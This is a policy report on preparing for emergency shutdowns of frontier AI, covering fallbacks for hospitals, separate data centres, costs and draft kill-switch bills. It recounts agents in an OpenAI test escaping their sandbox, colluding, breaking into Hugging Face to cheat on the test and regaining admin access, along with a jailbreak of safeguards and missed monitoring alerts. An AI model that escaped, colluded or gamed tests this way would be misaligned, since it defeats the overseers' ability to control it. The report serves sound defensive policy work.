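Many hospitals use AI, but it is less clear how many would struggle without it. In a survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5 percent had generative AI built into their records system in 2024, and another 24.7 percent planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. A survey of 120 health systems found that 75 percent used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59 percent in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

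These percentages combine very different uses. If a tool that drafts doctors' notes stops working, the doctors type their own notes and perhaps see fewer patients that day. If the AI has been deciding which scans a radiologist should read first, and the hospital no longer employs the people who used to do that, a patient with a stroke may wait too long.

British financial regulators have become more worried over the year. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that in April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that firms hadn't yet adopted AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that this was changing quickly. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, explained that the committee's concerns in July included a precautionary shutdown of a shared service, which could disrupt many firms at once. It counted frontier AI companies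 among the outside suppliers that could cause such problems.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting of people from banks, insurers and technology companies. One working group found few alternatives to the main suppliers of models and computing, though this finding is suggestive at best because it came partly from a survey of members' own contacts. The group thought the lack of alternatives mattered most where AI supports services whose failure could threaten a firm or financial stability. Another group thought problems could spread between firms within minutes of a supplier's outage.

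Most critical services can probably still manage without AI for a few hours, because outages already force them to. The monitoring company Ookla counted 51 days with major AI outages in the first quarter of 2026, compared with six a year earlier, according to *AI Outages Jumped 750% in a Year*. A hospital that couldn't cope with a short outage would probably know by now. But an emergency shutdown could last for weeks, as the June suspension did.

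Some organizations need AI most during the emergency. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, its staff used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They first tried frontier models from commercial suppliers, but the suppliers' safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on their own machines. It advises others to choose and vet such a model before they need it. The organizations that had been using Mythos 5 to defend critical infrastructure could also have used a replacement when they lost it for two weeks in June.

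### Fallbacks that share the fault

A fallback can be an older model from the same company, a model from another supplier, an open-weight model on the service's own machines, or people working by hand. The older model is usually the easiest to switch to, because the contract, the logins and most of the software stay the same. Anthropic already does this for single requests, automatically sending a request to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's safety filters block it.

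Whether the older model is a safe replacement depends on why the newer one had to stop. After the June order, Anthropic tested eight other models on the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report, and all eight could produce it. They included Opus 4.8, the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. A customer who switched from Fable 5 to any of these was still using a model that could produce the attack demonstration.

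Anthropic concluded that the danger was minor. It had an obvious interest in saying so, though the government did lift the controls after Anthropic added a new filter. If the danger had been serious, turning off Fable 5 alone would have achieved very little, and the fallbacks would have had to stop too.

| Why the model had to stop | Older model from the same company | Model from another supplier |
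|---|---|---|
| Its training made it behave dangerously | Probably safe, unless it had similar training | Probably safe |
| Users can get around its safeguards | May have the same weakness, but may be able to do less harm | May have the same weakness |
| An agent or intruder controls the company's systems | Unsafe | Probably safe, unless the companies share a cloud |
| Officials turned off the campus it runs on | Stops too if it runs there | Keeps running if it is elsewhere |

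Stopping only the newest model frees its chips to run the older one, but cutting power to the whole campus stops both. A company that wants the older model to stay available in that case should keep enough copies at a different site, with a separate control plane.

An open-weight model on a hospital's own machines would keep running through nearly all of these shutdowns, though it would be somewhat less capable than a frontier model. UK Finance cites evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the frontier in hacking ability. If the gap is similar for medical work, it would hardly matter for most of what a hospital does. Futurum's *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* (2026) describes the June suspension as a new argument for such models, especially outside the United States. But the hospital has to maintain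 and secure the machines itself.

### Reserved service and practice drills

Switching to another supplier works only if that supplier has spare capacity. On September 3, 2026, Claude was partly unavailable for almost three hours, and SpaceXAI's Grok also failed that day. According to Info-Tech Research Group, the outages may have been unrelated, but automatic retries of failed requests and customers switching services may have added to the load.

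In a simple example, three suppliers can each handle 100 units of traffic and normally handle 70. If one stops and all its customers move, the other two receive 210 units but can handle only 200, so about one request in 21 fails. If hospitals, banks and utilities account for 5 percent of the traffic, or 10.5 units, the remaining suppliers could serve all of them by giving them priority. The suppliers would need to know which customers these are, and the customers would need working accounts with more than one supplier.

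A supplier could run a reserved service for critical users on separate machines. Only listed organizations could use it, and it might have no internet access and no ability to act outside the conversation. The supplier could then stop the public service and leave this one running. The June 26 exemption for Mythos 5 created a service of this sort, but the government and Anthropic had to arrange it while the model was off.

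This makes sense when the danger comes from members of the public misusing the model, since a hospital is unlikely to do that. It makes much less sense when the model itself is deceiving or attacking people. Restrictions do help in that case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one kind of dangerous behavior in the company's tests could become over 100 times rarer when a model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. But a hospital shouldn't depend on a model that its maker thinks may be out of control, and would be safer with an unrelated model or with paper.

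Drills would show which of these plans work. A hospital could turn off its main model for a whole shift, time the switch to the fallback, and count the extra mistakes and delays. Several hospitals should do it on the same day, because the fallback may have enough capacity for one hospital but not for fifty. Staff also need to practice working without any AI, since people who haven't done a job by hand for two years will be slow at it.

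The Bank of England's consortium favors exercises like these, and the Bank is considering AI scenarios for its tests of financial firms, with an emphasis on failures that hit many firms together. Customers can also prepare through their contracts with AI suppliers. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* cites a lawyer who says some companies already ask for the ability to intervene when a system goes wrong. A hospital could ask for reserved capacity and as much warning as possible in the same negotiations.

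### Why a copy needs so little hardware

None of these design measures help if the dangerous system is running anywhere its developer did not put it. This can happen because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it.

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and writing text with it takes about two. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took as many operations as writing roughly 35 billion answers of a thousand words each.

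Meta used about 16,000 H100 chips so that training would take months and not centuries. Running the trained model mainly requires enough memory to hold its parameters, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so six chips are enough to store the model. An ordinary server has eight, which leaves some room to spare and is one two-thousandth of the number Meta used for training. Newer models may need more memory, but each chip also holds more in newer generations.

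A separate campus is therefore much better at stopping training than a model that has already escaped. A training run can't easily continue anywhere else, so turning off the campus ends it. But if an agent has copied its model out, or someone has stolen it, the copy can run on a single rented server in any cloud region. That server may be in the same building as the hospital's records, which is the situation physical separation was supposed to avoid.

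A rule that sends known AI customers to AI-only buildings can't cover a customer who lies about what it is running, so cloud companies would still need granular controls in their ordinary buildings. However, an AI-only building's outgoing connections are easier to watch and limit because the building has only one kind of work in it.

### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

An AI system can also reach computers far outside its data center while still running there. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. Agents running on the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. An internal research model did most of this, according to OpenAI's technical report, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

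OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents also used four accounts on four other companies' services. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

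The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the company could stop the source of the attack without anyone else's help. METR reports that the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, though it doesn't know why so many ended at once. Several companies had to close the access the models had gained elsewhere. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion when OpenAI contacted it about what OpenAI had found.

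Finding every copy took OpenAI longer, even on its own machines:

- July 19: A security alert led staff to begin stopping the tests.
- July 20: They found evidence linking their models to the break-in.
- July 23: Staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models.
- July 25: OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model and of models derived from it.
- July 29: Staff found one more version from the same family, which was getting little use, and shut it down.

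Shutting down one group of agents also didn't remove the material those agents had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found some of it and used it to regain administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Searching for such material would delay a restart.

OpenAI's customers lost no service because the main model was a research prototype that none of them used. In June, stopping a three-day-old model had cut off users around the world. Both companies stopped particular models and left the data centers running, so the difference in harm came entirely from who was using the models.

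OpenAI also had chances to act sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. A false alarm in a research lab wastes some computing time, but shutting down a model that hospitals use would interrupt care. An automatic shutdown of such a model should therefore come with an automatic fallback.

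### One site, known sites and unknown sites

What prepared infrastructure can do in an emergency depends mostly on where the system is running and whether anybody knows.

| Where the system runs | What prepared infrastructure adds | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| One site | A rack, hall or building switch can stop it without stopping critical services | Being sure there are no copies elsewhere |
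| Several known sites | Each site can make a narrow cut, and a shared list shows where to make it | Stopping every copy at about the same time |
| Unknown sites | Good records narrow the search, and fallbacks keep critical services going | Finding the copies |

When the AI runs at only one site, separation and granular controls meet nearly all the requirements set out in the previous sections. The cyber agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario is in this situation, provided it really is confined to its leased hall. This may also be the only situation in which cutting the power is a sensible first step.

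When a model runs at several known sites, a small chance of failure at each can make it likely that at least one will fail. Suppose there are 20 sites, and each has a 95 percent chance of stopping its copies at the first attempt. If the sites succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Giving every site a backup switch that works 95 percent of the time when the main switch fails raises that chance to about 95 percent, which is more than a slightly better main switch would achieve.

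The sites should also close their outside connections first, and all at the same time, so somebody has to be able to call all 20 operators, some of whom may work for competing companies. The June suspension shows that cloud companies will relay a developer's request to stop serving a model, but those companies had no reason to resist, and the model wasn't trying to stay on.

Copies running at unknown sites can't be switched off until someone finds them. Shutting down every region where a copy could be would do enormous harm and still might not work, because a single missed server could keep the system running. Stopping the known copies is still worthwhile if it slows the system down, but it may also warn the undiscovered ones.

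Preparation helps less directly in these cases. An operator with accurate records can check its own buildings quickly, and a building with no AI chips is easy to rule out as a place where a large model could be running. Hospitals and banks with tested fallbacks can stay open during a search that lasts for weeks, so officials have less reason to end the search early.

An emergency can move from the top of the table to the bottom quickly. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having high-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. At that point, staff could have prevented the break-in by stopping a test that no customer was using.

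## Whether companies would pay for separation

Preparing for an emergency shutdown costs money every year, even if the emergency never comes. Companies already pay for some of the preparation because it makes their ordinary business cheaper or more reliable. The rest mostly protects other people, such as patients whose hospital keeps its records in the same building. An operator that pays for it could lose customers to a cheaper rival.

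### Splitting a shared pool of machines

Cloud companies save money by letting customers share machines, because customers rarely all need them at once. The same is true of warehouses that share stock. According to *A Copula Approach to Inventory Pooling Problems with Newsvendor Products* (2012), a 1979 paper by Eppen showed that sharing saves more when demands are less closely linked.

To estimate how many machines an operator needs, take the average demand and add a safety margin:

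capacity = average demand + (multiple × standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how far demand typically strays from its average. If demand follows a bell curve, a multiple of 2.33 gives the operator enough machines 99 percent of the time.

Suppose two groups of customers each need 100 machines on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and their demands are independent. In separate buildings, each group needs 100 + 2.33 × 20 = 146.6 machines, or about 293 in total. If they share a building, their combined demand averages 200 machines, but its standard deviation is only √(20² + 20²) = 28.3, because one group is often quiet while the other is busy. They then need 200 + 2.33 × 28.3, or about 266 machines. Separation therefore requires about 10 percent more machines.

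The penalty depends heavily on whether the two groups are busy at the same time:

| How the demands move | Correlation | Machines if shared | Extra machines if separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tends to rise as the other falls | −0.5 | 247 | 19% |
| Independently | 0 | 266 | 10% |
| Partly together | 0.5 | 281 | 4% |
| Always together | 1 | 293 | None |

Customers in one region mostly work the same hours, so their demands probably rise and fall together to some extent, which would put the penalty below 10 percent. Steadier demand would also reduce the penalty in this example. With a standard deviation of 5, two independent groups would need only 3 percent more machines if separated than if they shared. However, *Multi-location Newsvendor* (2026) cites research showing that more variable demand doesn't always make sharing more valuable.

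Separating training from inference could be expensive, because an operator can use the same chips to answer users' questions during the day and train models at night. But protecting a hospital's records doesn't require that split, since a building used only for AI can handle both training and inference.

Moving AI away from ordinary hosting should cost much less, because AI chips and ordinary servers mostly can't replace each other. A company that needs 10,000 GPUs and 50,000 ordinary servers needs the same number of each whether they are in one building or two. Any waste would be in what they share, mainly power, cooling and spare equipment.

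Small AI models are an exception. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes SLINFER, a system that lets several small or mid-sized language models share hardware. Sharing alone raised the hardware's capacity by 47 to 62 percent, and sharing combined with the use of ordinary processors raised it by 86 to 154 percent. SLINFER is for models that get few requests, and a hospital's fallback model would usually get few. A hospital that keeps such a model on its own chips will leave them idle most of the time, so several hospitals could save a good deal of money by sharing a model.

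### What separate clouds cost today

The cheapest separation on sale is a server that no other customer uses. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* lists a fee of $2 an hour for each region, however many of these servers the customer runs, on top of the charge for each server. The regional fee comes to $17,520 a year, or less than 2 percent of the bill for a hospital group that spends $1 million a year on hosting. But this separation gives little protection, because another customer may be using the next server in the rack, and both servers depend on the same power and control plane.

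Amazon also sells Dedicated Local Zones, which are whole sites reserved for one customer or community in a place the customer chooses. Amazon (2023) markets them partly as a way to satisfy regulators.

The most complete example of separation is probably the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Its sites are physically separate from Amazon's other regions, and only staff based in the EU run them. It also has its own control, billing and login systems, according to Futurum Group's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure*. A failure like the one in Virginia therefore shouldn't spread to it.

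AWS estimated that customers would pay 10 to 15 percent more for its European Sovereign Cloud than for its ordinary Frankfurt region. tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) compared six common services and found that each cost about 15 percent more. A smaller comparison by european.cloud found the new cloud slightly cheaper than Frankfurt, which its author couldn't explain. The author may have compared euro prices with dollar prices without converting them, since in every row of tecRacer's comparison the price in euros is a slightly smaller number than the Frankfurt price in dollars.

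Amazon's GovCloud regions, which serve US government agencies and their contractors, have similar premiums. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-West)* puts the average server price in the western region 10 percent above that in Amazon's cheapest region, and CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)* puts the eastern region's average 17.8 percent above it. The western region is the 17th cheapest of 36, so about half of Amazon's regions charge more.

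Separation also gives customers less choice. The western GovCloud region offers about half of Amazon's server types, and the eastern one offers 38 percent. The European cloud opened without any GPU servers, and the only AI models on its model service were two of Amazon's own. A hospital that moved there in January would have been well protected from an AI shutdown in Frankfurt, but it would have needed another provider for a frontier model.

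These clouds show that customers will pay about 10 to 15 percent more for separation when they have a strong reason. They are weaker evidence that customers would pay for it to prepare for an AI emergency, because the buyers wanted protection from foreign governments and spies, and the sellers don't promise to keep frontier AI out. The premium may also be well above or below what the separation costs Amazon.

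Moving the critical services may be cheaper than moving the AI. A hospital group's records might fill three racks, while a frontier AI system in the same hall might fill about fifty. It seems unfair to charge the hospital for a danger its neighbor created, but the cloud company could pay for the hospital's move and still spend less than it would on moving the AI.

### Britain's ring-fenced banks

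Britain has already required one industry to separate its essential services from its riskier business. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament made the largest banks put household deposits and payments into a company separate from their investment banking. The rules took effect in 2019 and now apply to five banking groups.

HM Treasury's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill* (2013) predicted that ring-fencing would cost the banks £1.5 billion to £4 billion a year. Most of that was the cost of the extra capital each half of a bank would need to absorb its own losses. Running costs, such as duplicate computer systems, made up only £150 million to £530 million.

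For *Ringfencing and proprietary trading regime* (2022), an independent panel reviewed the results of the separation. The banks told it that they had spent about £2.9 billion on setup and were paying another £1.5 billion a year, including £0.5 billion in running costs. The panel treated these figures as indicative because the banks had trouble isolating the costs. Still, both the setup and running costs were close to the top of the official forecast.

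A data center has no equivalent of the extra capital, so the running costs are the better guide. They come to about £570 million in today's prices, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026). That is around 2.3 percent of the £24.7 billion the ring-fenced banks spent on administration in 2025.

The regulator now wants to relax part of the separation. One rule stops a ring-fenced bank from regularly using services from the rest of its group, including data centers, unless they come from a dedicated service company or another ring-fenced company. In July 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP10/26* (2026) proposed deleting this rule. The regulator thinks the change would save the banks £28 million to £170 million a year, probably toward the lower end. Newer rules make banks identify their critical services and sign contracts that keep those services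 going if another part of the group fails. The government is less willing to relax the financial separation. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) rejected letting ring-fenced banks and the rest of their groups share funding more freely, because each would then depend more on the other's survival.

A cloud company could fairly cite this as a case where regulators tried separate operations and decided that contracts were enough. But contracts work better against bankruptcy than against a power cut. When a bank's sister company fails, a contract can oblige someone to keep that company's servers running, which is impossible once an official has opened the breaker.

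The bank rules also show what can go wrong with an absolute ban. At first, ring-fenced banks couldn't lend to many kinds of financial firm, however small the loan. The panel reported in 2022 that one bank was checking about 1.3 million customer records a day to find such firms, and that some banks refused them as customers altogether. One small firm with £360,000 in savings lost its account this way. It approached more than 20 other banks and got two offers, neither of which it wanted. The government has since loosened the ban, and according to HM Treasury the rules now permit exposures of up to £100,000 to such firms. If a law banned frontier AI from any building with a critical service in it, cloud companies might similarly turn away small clinics rather than check whether they counted as critical. A minimum size and a way to grant exceptions would help.

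A similar law in France had a harsher result. It required large banks to put much of their trading into separate subsidiaries, all of which have since closed, partly because they were too small to compete. Frontier AI companies are big enough to fill their own buildings in the United States, but it might be hard to find enough customers for an AI-only building in a small country.

### What operators would lose and gain

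The operators' best argument against separation is that it can leave power unused. They can order more servers, but Clark and colleagues note that getting permission to connect a new site to the grid can take years in the United Kingdom. Suppose separation leaves 5 MW of a 100 MW connection unused. If a megawatt supports 700 AI chips that each rent for $2 an hour, the operator loses about $61 million a year in rent. Operators also lose rent if they reserve chips for hospitals when chips are scarce, because the reserved chips earn little while other customers wait.

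Operators can avoid much of this loss by putting the separate buildings on one campus. Two buildings with their own switches can share a grid connection, so one can use the power that the other doesn't need. But a fault or shutdown at the shared substation would affect both. Sites in different towns can't share power this way, so whatever one doesn't use is lost.

Operators also say that customers want AI close to their data, but few uses are sensitive to the delay that distance adds, and moving the data is usually cheap. A 100,000-word request is about 0.6 megabytes, so sending a million of them would cost $12 at two cents a gigabyte, a typical charge for moving data between cloud regions. Convenience is a better reason to keep AI and data together, because a customer who buys everything from one company needs only one contract and one security review. A cloud company could keep that arrangement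 and answer the AI requests from another building, although the shared login would remain a weak point.

Supporters of separation can point to savings unrelated to emergencies. A mixed building needs power reliable enough for a hospital, while an AI-only building can use less reliable power. Microsoft's Atlanta site, for example, leaves out generators and batteries for its GPUs. Separation also spares the hospital the sudden swings in power demand that AI training can cause, and leaves it with fewer neighbors that hackers or hostile governments would want to attack.

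Insurance ought to encourage separation too. An insurer wants its customers' losses to be independent, just as a cloud company wants its customers' demands to be. If one shutdown can stop 50 insured businesses in the same building, the insurer may face 50 claims at once, so it has a reason to charge less when those businesses are spread out.

The discount may be small. Policies that cover lost income from computer outages often exclude losses caused by government orders, and many pay nothing for the first several hours. An insurer that wouldn't have to pay for an ordered shutdown has little reason to reward an operator for limiting one. It has more reason to care about fires and ordinary outages, which separation also helps with. The insurer would probably want evidence that the switches work, which is one commercial reason to hold drills.

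The threat of lawsuits is also a weak incentive. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that showing who caused an AI system's harm is very complicated, because the model, the data and the company's management of them interact. An operator may reasonably guess that a court will never trace a hospital's losses to the operator's choice of circuit breakers.

An AI developer may benefit from sharing a data center with a hospital's computer systems. Officials would hesitate to cut the power there, which protects the developer whether or not anybody planned it. Moving the AI to its own site removes that protection. But a developer that shares a campus with competitors has good reason to want switches that can shut down one developer at a time, so that it doesn't go offline because of a competitor's model.

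### New buildings and existing ones

The controls are much cheaper to install before a building opens. At the density assumed above, a 25 MW AI hall holds 17,500 chips, which would cost about $550 million at 2025 prices for H100s. If the extra breakers, batteries and cabling cost $5 million, they would add less than 1 percent to that. Even at $20 million, they would add less than 4 percent.

If a hall that is already open has to close for two weeks while electricians install the same equipment, the operator loses $840,000 a day in rent, or nearly $12 million in total. The job then costs more than three times as much as it would have in a new hall. If the hall has two power paths, the electricians can work on one at a time and keep the servers running. That avoids most of the lost rent, but for part of the job a single fault could stop the entire hall.

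A mixed hall is harder still, because the operator may have to move some tenants. Each move risks an outage, and a hospital would have to retest its systems afterwards. The fire in Daejeon began during broadly similar work.

Operators can make some changes when they would be replacing equipment anyway. Servers usually last about five years, so an operator can put frontier AI on its own racks and network the next time it buys servers. Electrical switchgear commonly lasts decades, so waiting to replace it could leave a building without a hall switch until the 2040s.

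According to Clark and colleagues, the United Kingdom has about 2 GW of data centers, and the government estimates that it will need around 6 GW by 2030. If companies build all of that, roughly two-thirds of the 2030 total will be in sites or extensions that hadn't opened in 2026. A rule for new sites alone would therefore cover most of the capacity, although many hospital records would still be in the older buildings.

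### Who would pay for each measure

The table gives a rough judgment of how far ordinary business incentives would go.

| Measure | Who pays | Who benefits most | Do companies already buy it for other reasons? | What would make it common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training sites | AI developers and their investors | AI developers | Yes, to get enough power and fast networks | Nothing more for the largest sites |
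| Separate inference sites | Cloud companies, then their customers | Critical services | Sometimes, as sites for one customer | Purchasing conditions, or a condition for new sites |
| Logical separation | Cloud companies and tenants | Both | Yes, for security and regulation | Purchasing conditions |
| Selective power cuts | Data center operators | Other tenants and the public | Partly, to help the grid | A mandate or a condition for grid connection |
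| Shutdown drills | Operators and tenants | The public | Companies test backup power, but seldom a full shutdown | A mandate |

A purchasing condition works when the buyer also benefits from it. A health service could refuse to host patient records in any building where they would share a main switch with frontier AI, and could demand a separate control plane and a yearly test. If enough hospitals and government departments asked for the same terms, cloud companies would have a reason to offer them as a standard product, as Amazon did with GovCloud.

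This approach has gaps. Many hospitals buy software from a company that rents its servers from another company, so the hospital has no contract with whoever owns the building. Each company would have to pass the condition on to its own supplier, and the software company might not know which building its servers are in. Small clinics have little bargaining power in any case.

Operators need more outside pressure to install hall switches, because most of the benefit goes to tenants who will never know that the switches exist. Bhargava calls it "costly and burdensome" to build shutdown functions into AI systems and expects some opposition to a law that requires them. The electrical part looks affordable in a new hall, but an operator that pays for it gets no extra rent, and rivals that don't install it can charge less. A rule that applies to every new site removes that disadvantage.

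Operators also have good reason to put off shutdown drills. Turning off a 25 MW AI hall for two hours would cost about $70,000 in lost rent, which is trivial for an operator of that size. The greater risk is that something won't restart, or that the test will reveal a fault the operator would then have to fix and perhaps disclose. A drill across several companies also needs somebody to choose the date.

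Governments can also offer companies something in exchange for separation. In October 2026, the UK government published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant, which gives developers of strategic data centers help with quicker grid connections if the data centers pass tests that include environmental standards and investment in local skills. The government could add a test for hall switches and for keeping critical services out of frontier AI buildings. If passing it got a 100 MW site connected six months sooner, the operator would gain roughly $600 million in rent at the prices assumed above, far more than the switches would cost.

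## What proposed laws would require operators to build

Lawmakers in Washington, London and Sacramento have drafted rules for shutting down AI. None of the drafts would require operators to keep frontier AI out of buildings that host critical services. The drafts differ on nearly everything else, including whether the building's owner has any duties.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the House on July 23, 2026, and it went to committee. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write a rule for the biggest AI companies. Each company would have to be able to do four things:

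1. Stop a model from answering requests.
2. End all users' access to it.
3. Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the model down.

The third is the most useful for bystanders, because it lets a company cut off one dangerous customer and keep serving hospitals. But all four treat the AI as a service someone logs in to. The bill doesn't mention racks, halls or power, and a company could comply with a few commands in management software that a dangerous agent might have taken over.

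The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider making companies able to throttle a system, but the Secretary could decide against it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, slightly overstates the requirement when it says companies would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. Other measures the Secretary would only have to consider include reducing the computing a model gets, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. If the final rule included that last measure, AI companies would have to prepare fallbacks for their customers, though an earlier version may share the newer one's fault.

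When writing the rule, the Secretary must also consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure". This is the bill's main protection for bystanders. A later shutdown order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but that standard does not include the harm the shutdown could do to bystanders.

Before giving an order, the Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but nobody responsible for hospitals or banks. Once ordered, the company must preserve the model and its records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials check compliance through an audit, remote data or a visit. There is no minimum notice period, so a hospital might hear about the order after its AI has stopped.

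The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives no such rights to a hospital that depended on the model.

The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaking its rules on emergency orders. But a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. Since the bill requires no drills, a company might first discover that its switch doesn't work on the day of the emergency, and then have 30 days to fix it without being fined.

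### Who and what the bill leaves out

The bill covers a company that runs an AI system that took over $100 million of computing to develop, or a product containing one, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It might well cover Amazon for the Claude models it sells on its own cloud. It doesn't cover a company that supplies only the building, the power or the chips, however much frontier AI runs inside. At the Abilene campus in Texas, the bill would cover OpenAI but not Crusoe, which operates the site. Site operators like Crusoe can open the breakers, but the bill wouldn't require them to install better ones or practice using them.

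This would be a serious problem in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, where a mid-sized firm turns a licensed model into a cyber agent and runs it in a leased hall. The firm probably earns too little for the bill to apply, and its landlord doesn't run any AI. The bill covers the model's original developer, but the developer doesn't control the agent. Homeland Security therefore couldn't give an order to anyone able to carry it out. The Secretary must update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers release their models, so a later rule could close this gap.

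The bill's emergency powers also require that a "covered incident" has already occurred. An incident is covered if an AI system sabotages an order to shut it down, hides what it is doing from a monitor, pursues a goal nobody gave it, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count.

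OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Lieu's office says the bill addresses problems from two incidents, including this attack, but the bill's exclusion for red-teaming and "other structured testing" may well cover it. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such definition. The drafters may not have known about the attack, since the text is stamped July 13, a week before OpenAI's staff linked their models to it.

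The second incident, the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, doesn't fit easily either. Officials acted because researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had reported that the model was disobeying its developer or had caused any deaths, so it is hard to see which covered incident the Secretary could have cited.

### Britain's last-resort clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, went at the problem from the other end and started with the data center. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, known as NC12, had 11 co-sponsors, including two Conservatives. As set out in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), it would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centers, or AI systems in them, in an emergency. The regulations would have to place four duties on the operator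 of any data center used to train or run AI:

- have the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown
- provide a secure channel for the minister's order
- hold regular exercises to check that the order arrives and works
- report on the incident and prevent a repeat before reopening

These duties are much closer to what a shared site needs, and they apply whether or not the operator runs the AI. Operators would also have to deal with their backup generators. But a main switch for the whole building might be enough to comply, because the clause mentions AI systems and whole data centers but not parts of a data center.

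It also defines AI broadly enough to include a spam filter, as any machine-based system that infers how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Almost every data center in Britain might therefore have to install equipment that lets a minister shut it down, including those that hold hospital records and run no frontier AI. This equipment would also give attackers another target at each site.

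The House of Commons hadn't considered NC12 by June 3, and the bill reached the House of Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a revised version in the Lords, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated August 26. The revised version extends the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and adds prison sentences of up to two years for breaking the rules.

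In both versions, a minister could stop an individual AI system only if many people in the United Kingdom, or providers of essential services, could use it. The cyber agent in the leased hall works for one firm, so it might not meet this test. NC12 uses the same test to define an emergency, so the agent's attacks might not count as one. The Lords version also counts emergencies caused by any AI system running in a data center, but the only power that clearly applies to the agent is the power to shut down the data center. A court might accept that the power to shut down a whole building includes the power to shut down one hall, but it would be safer to write that into the clause.

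Both versions require reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise an important computer system and that this poses a catastrophic risk. One kind of catastrophic risk is "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services". Turning off a large mixed data center could also cause such disruption, but neither version requires the minister to compare that risk with the risk from the compromised system. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving the order.

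Operators could ask the High Court to change or cancel a measure or to award compensation. This right is tied to the minister's powers to act against an operator suspected of breaking the rules, and the clause doesn't clearly extend it to an ordinary shutdown order. The Lords version is even less clear. It adds a subsection on prison sentences without renumbering the references, so the right to go to court now refers to those sentences. Neither version gives tenants their own right to apply.

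Kidron also proposed a requirement for the AI itself. Before offering certain AI services in the United Kingdom, a company would have to show the government's AI Security Institute that the services couldn't evade a shutdown or cross other "red lines". This would be hard to prove for a frontier model, and proving it wouldn't keep a hospital that shares the data center from losing service in a shutdown.

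### What the British government proposed instead

The UK government rejected the idea of a last-resort power in September. The Cabinet Office said on September 11 that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", Lloyd reports in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). According to a BBC report summarized in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available or was developed elsewhere.

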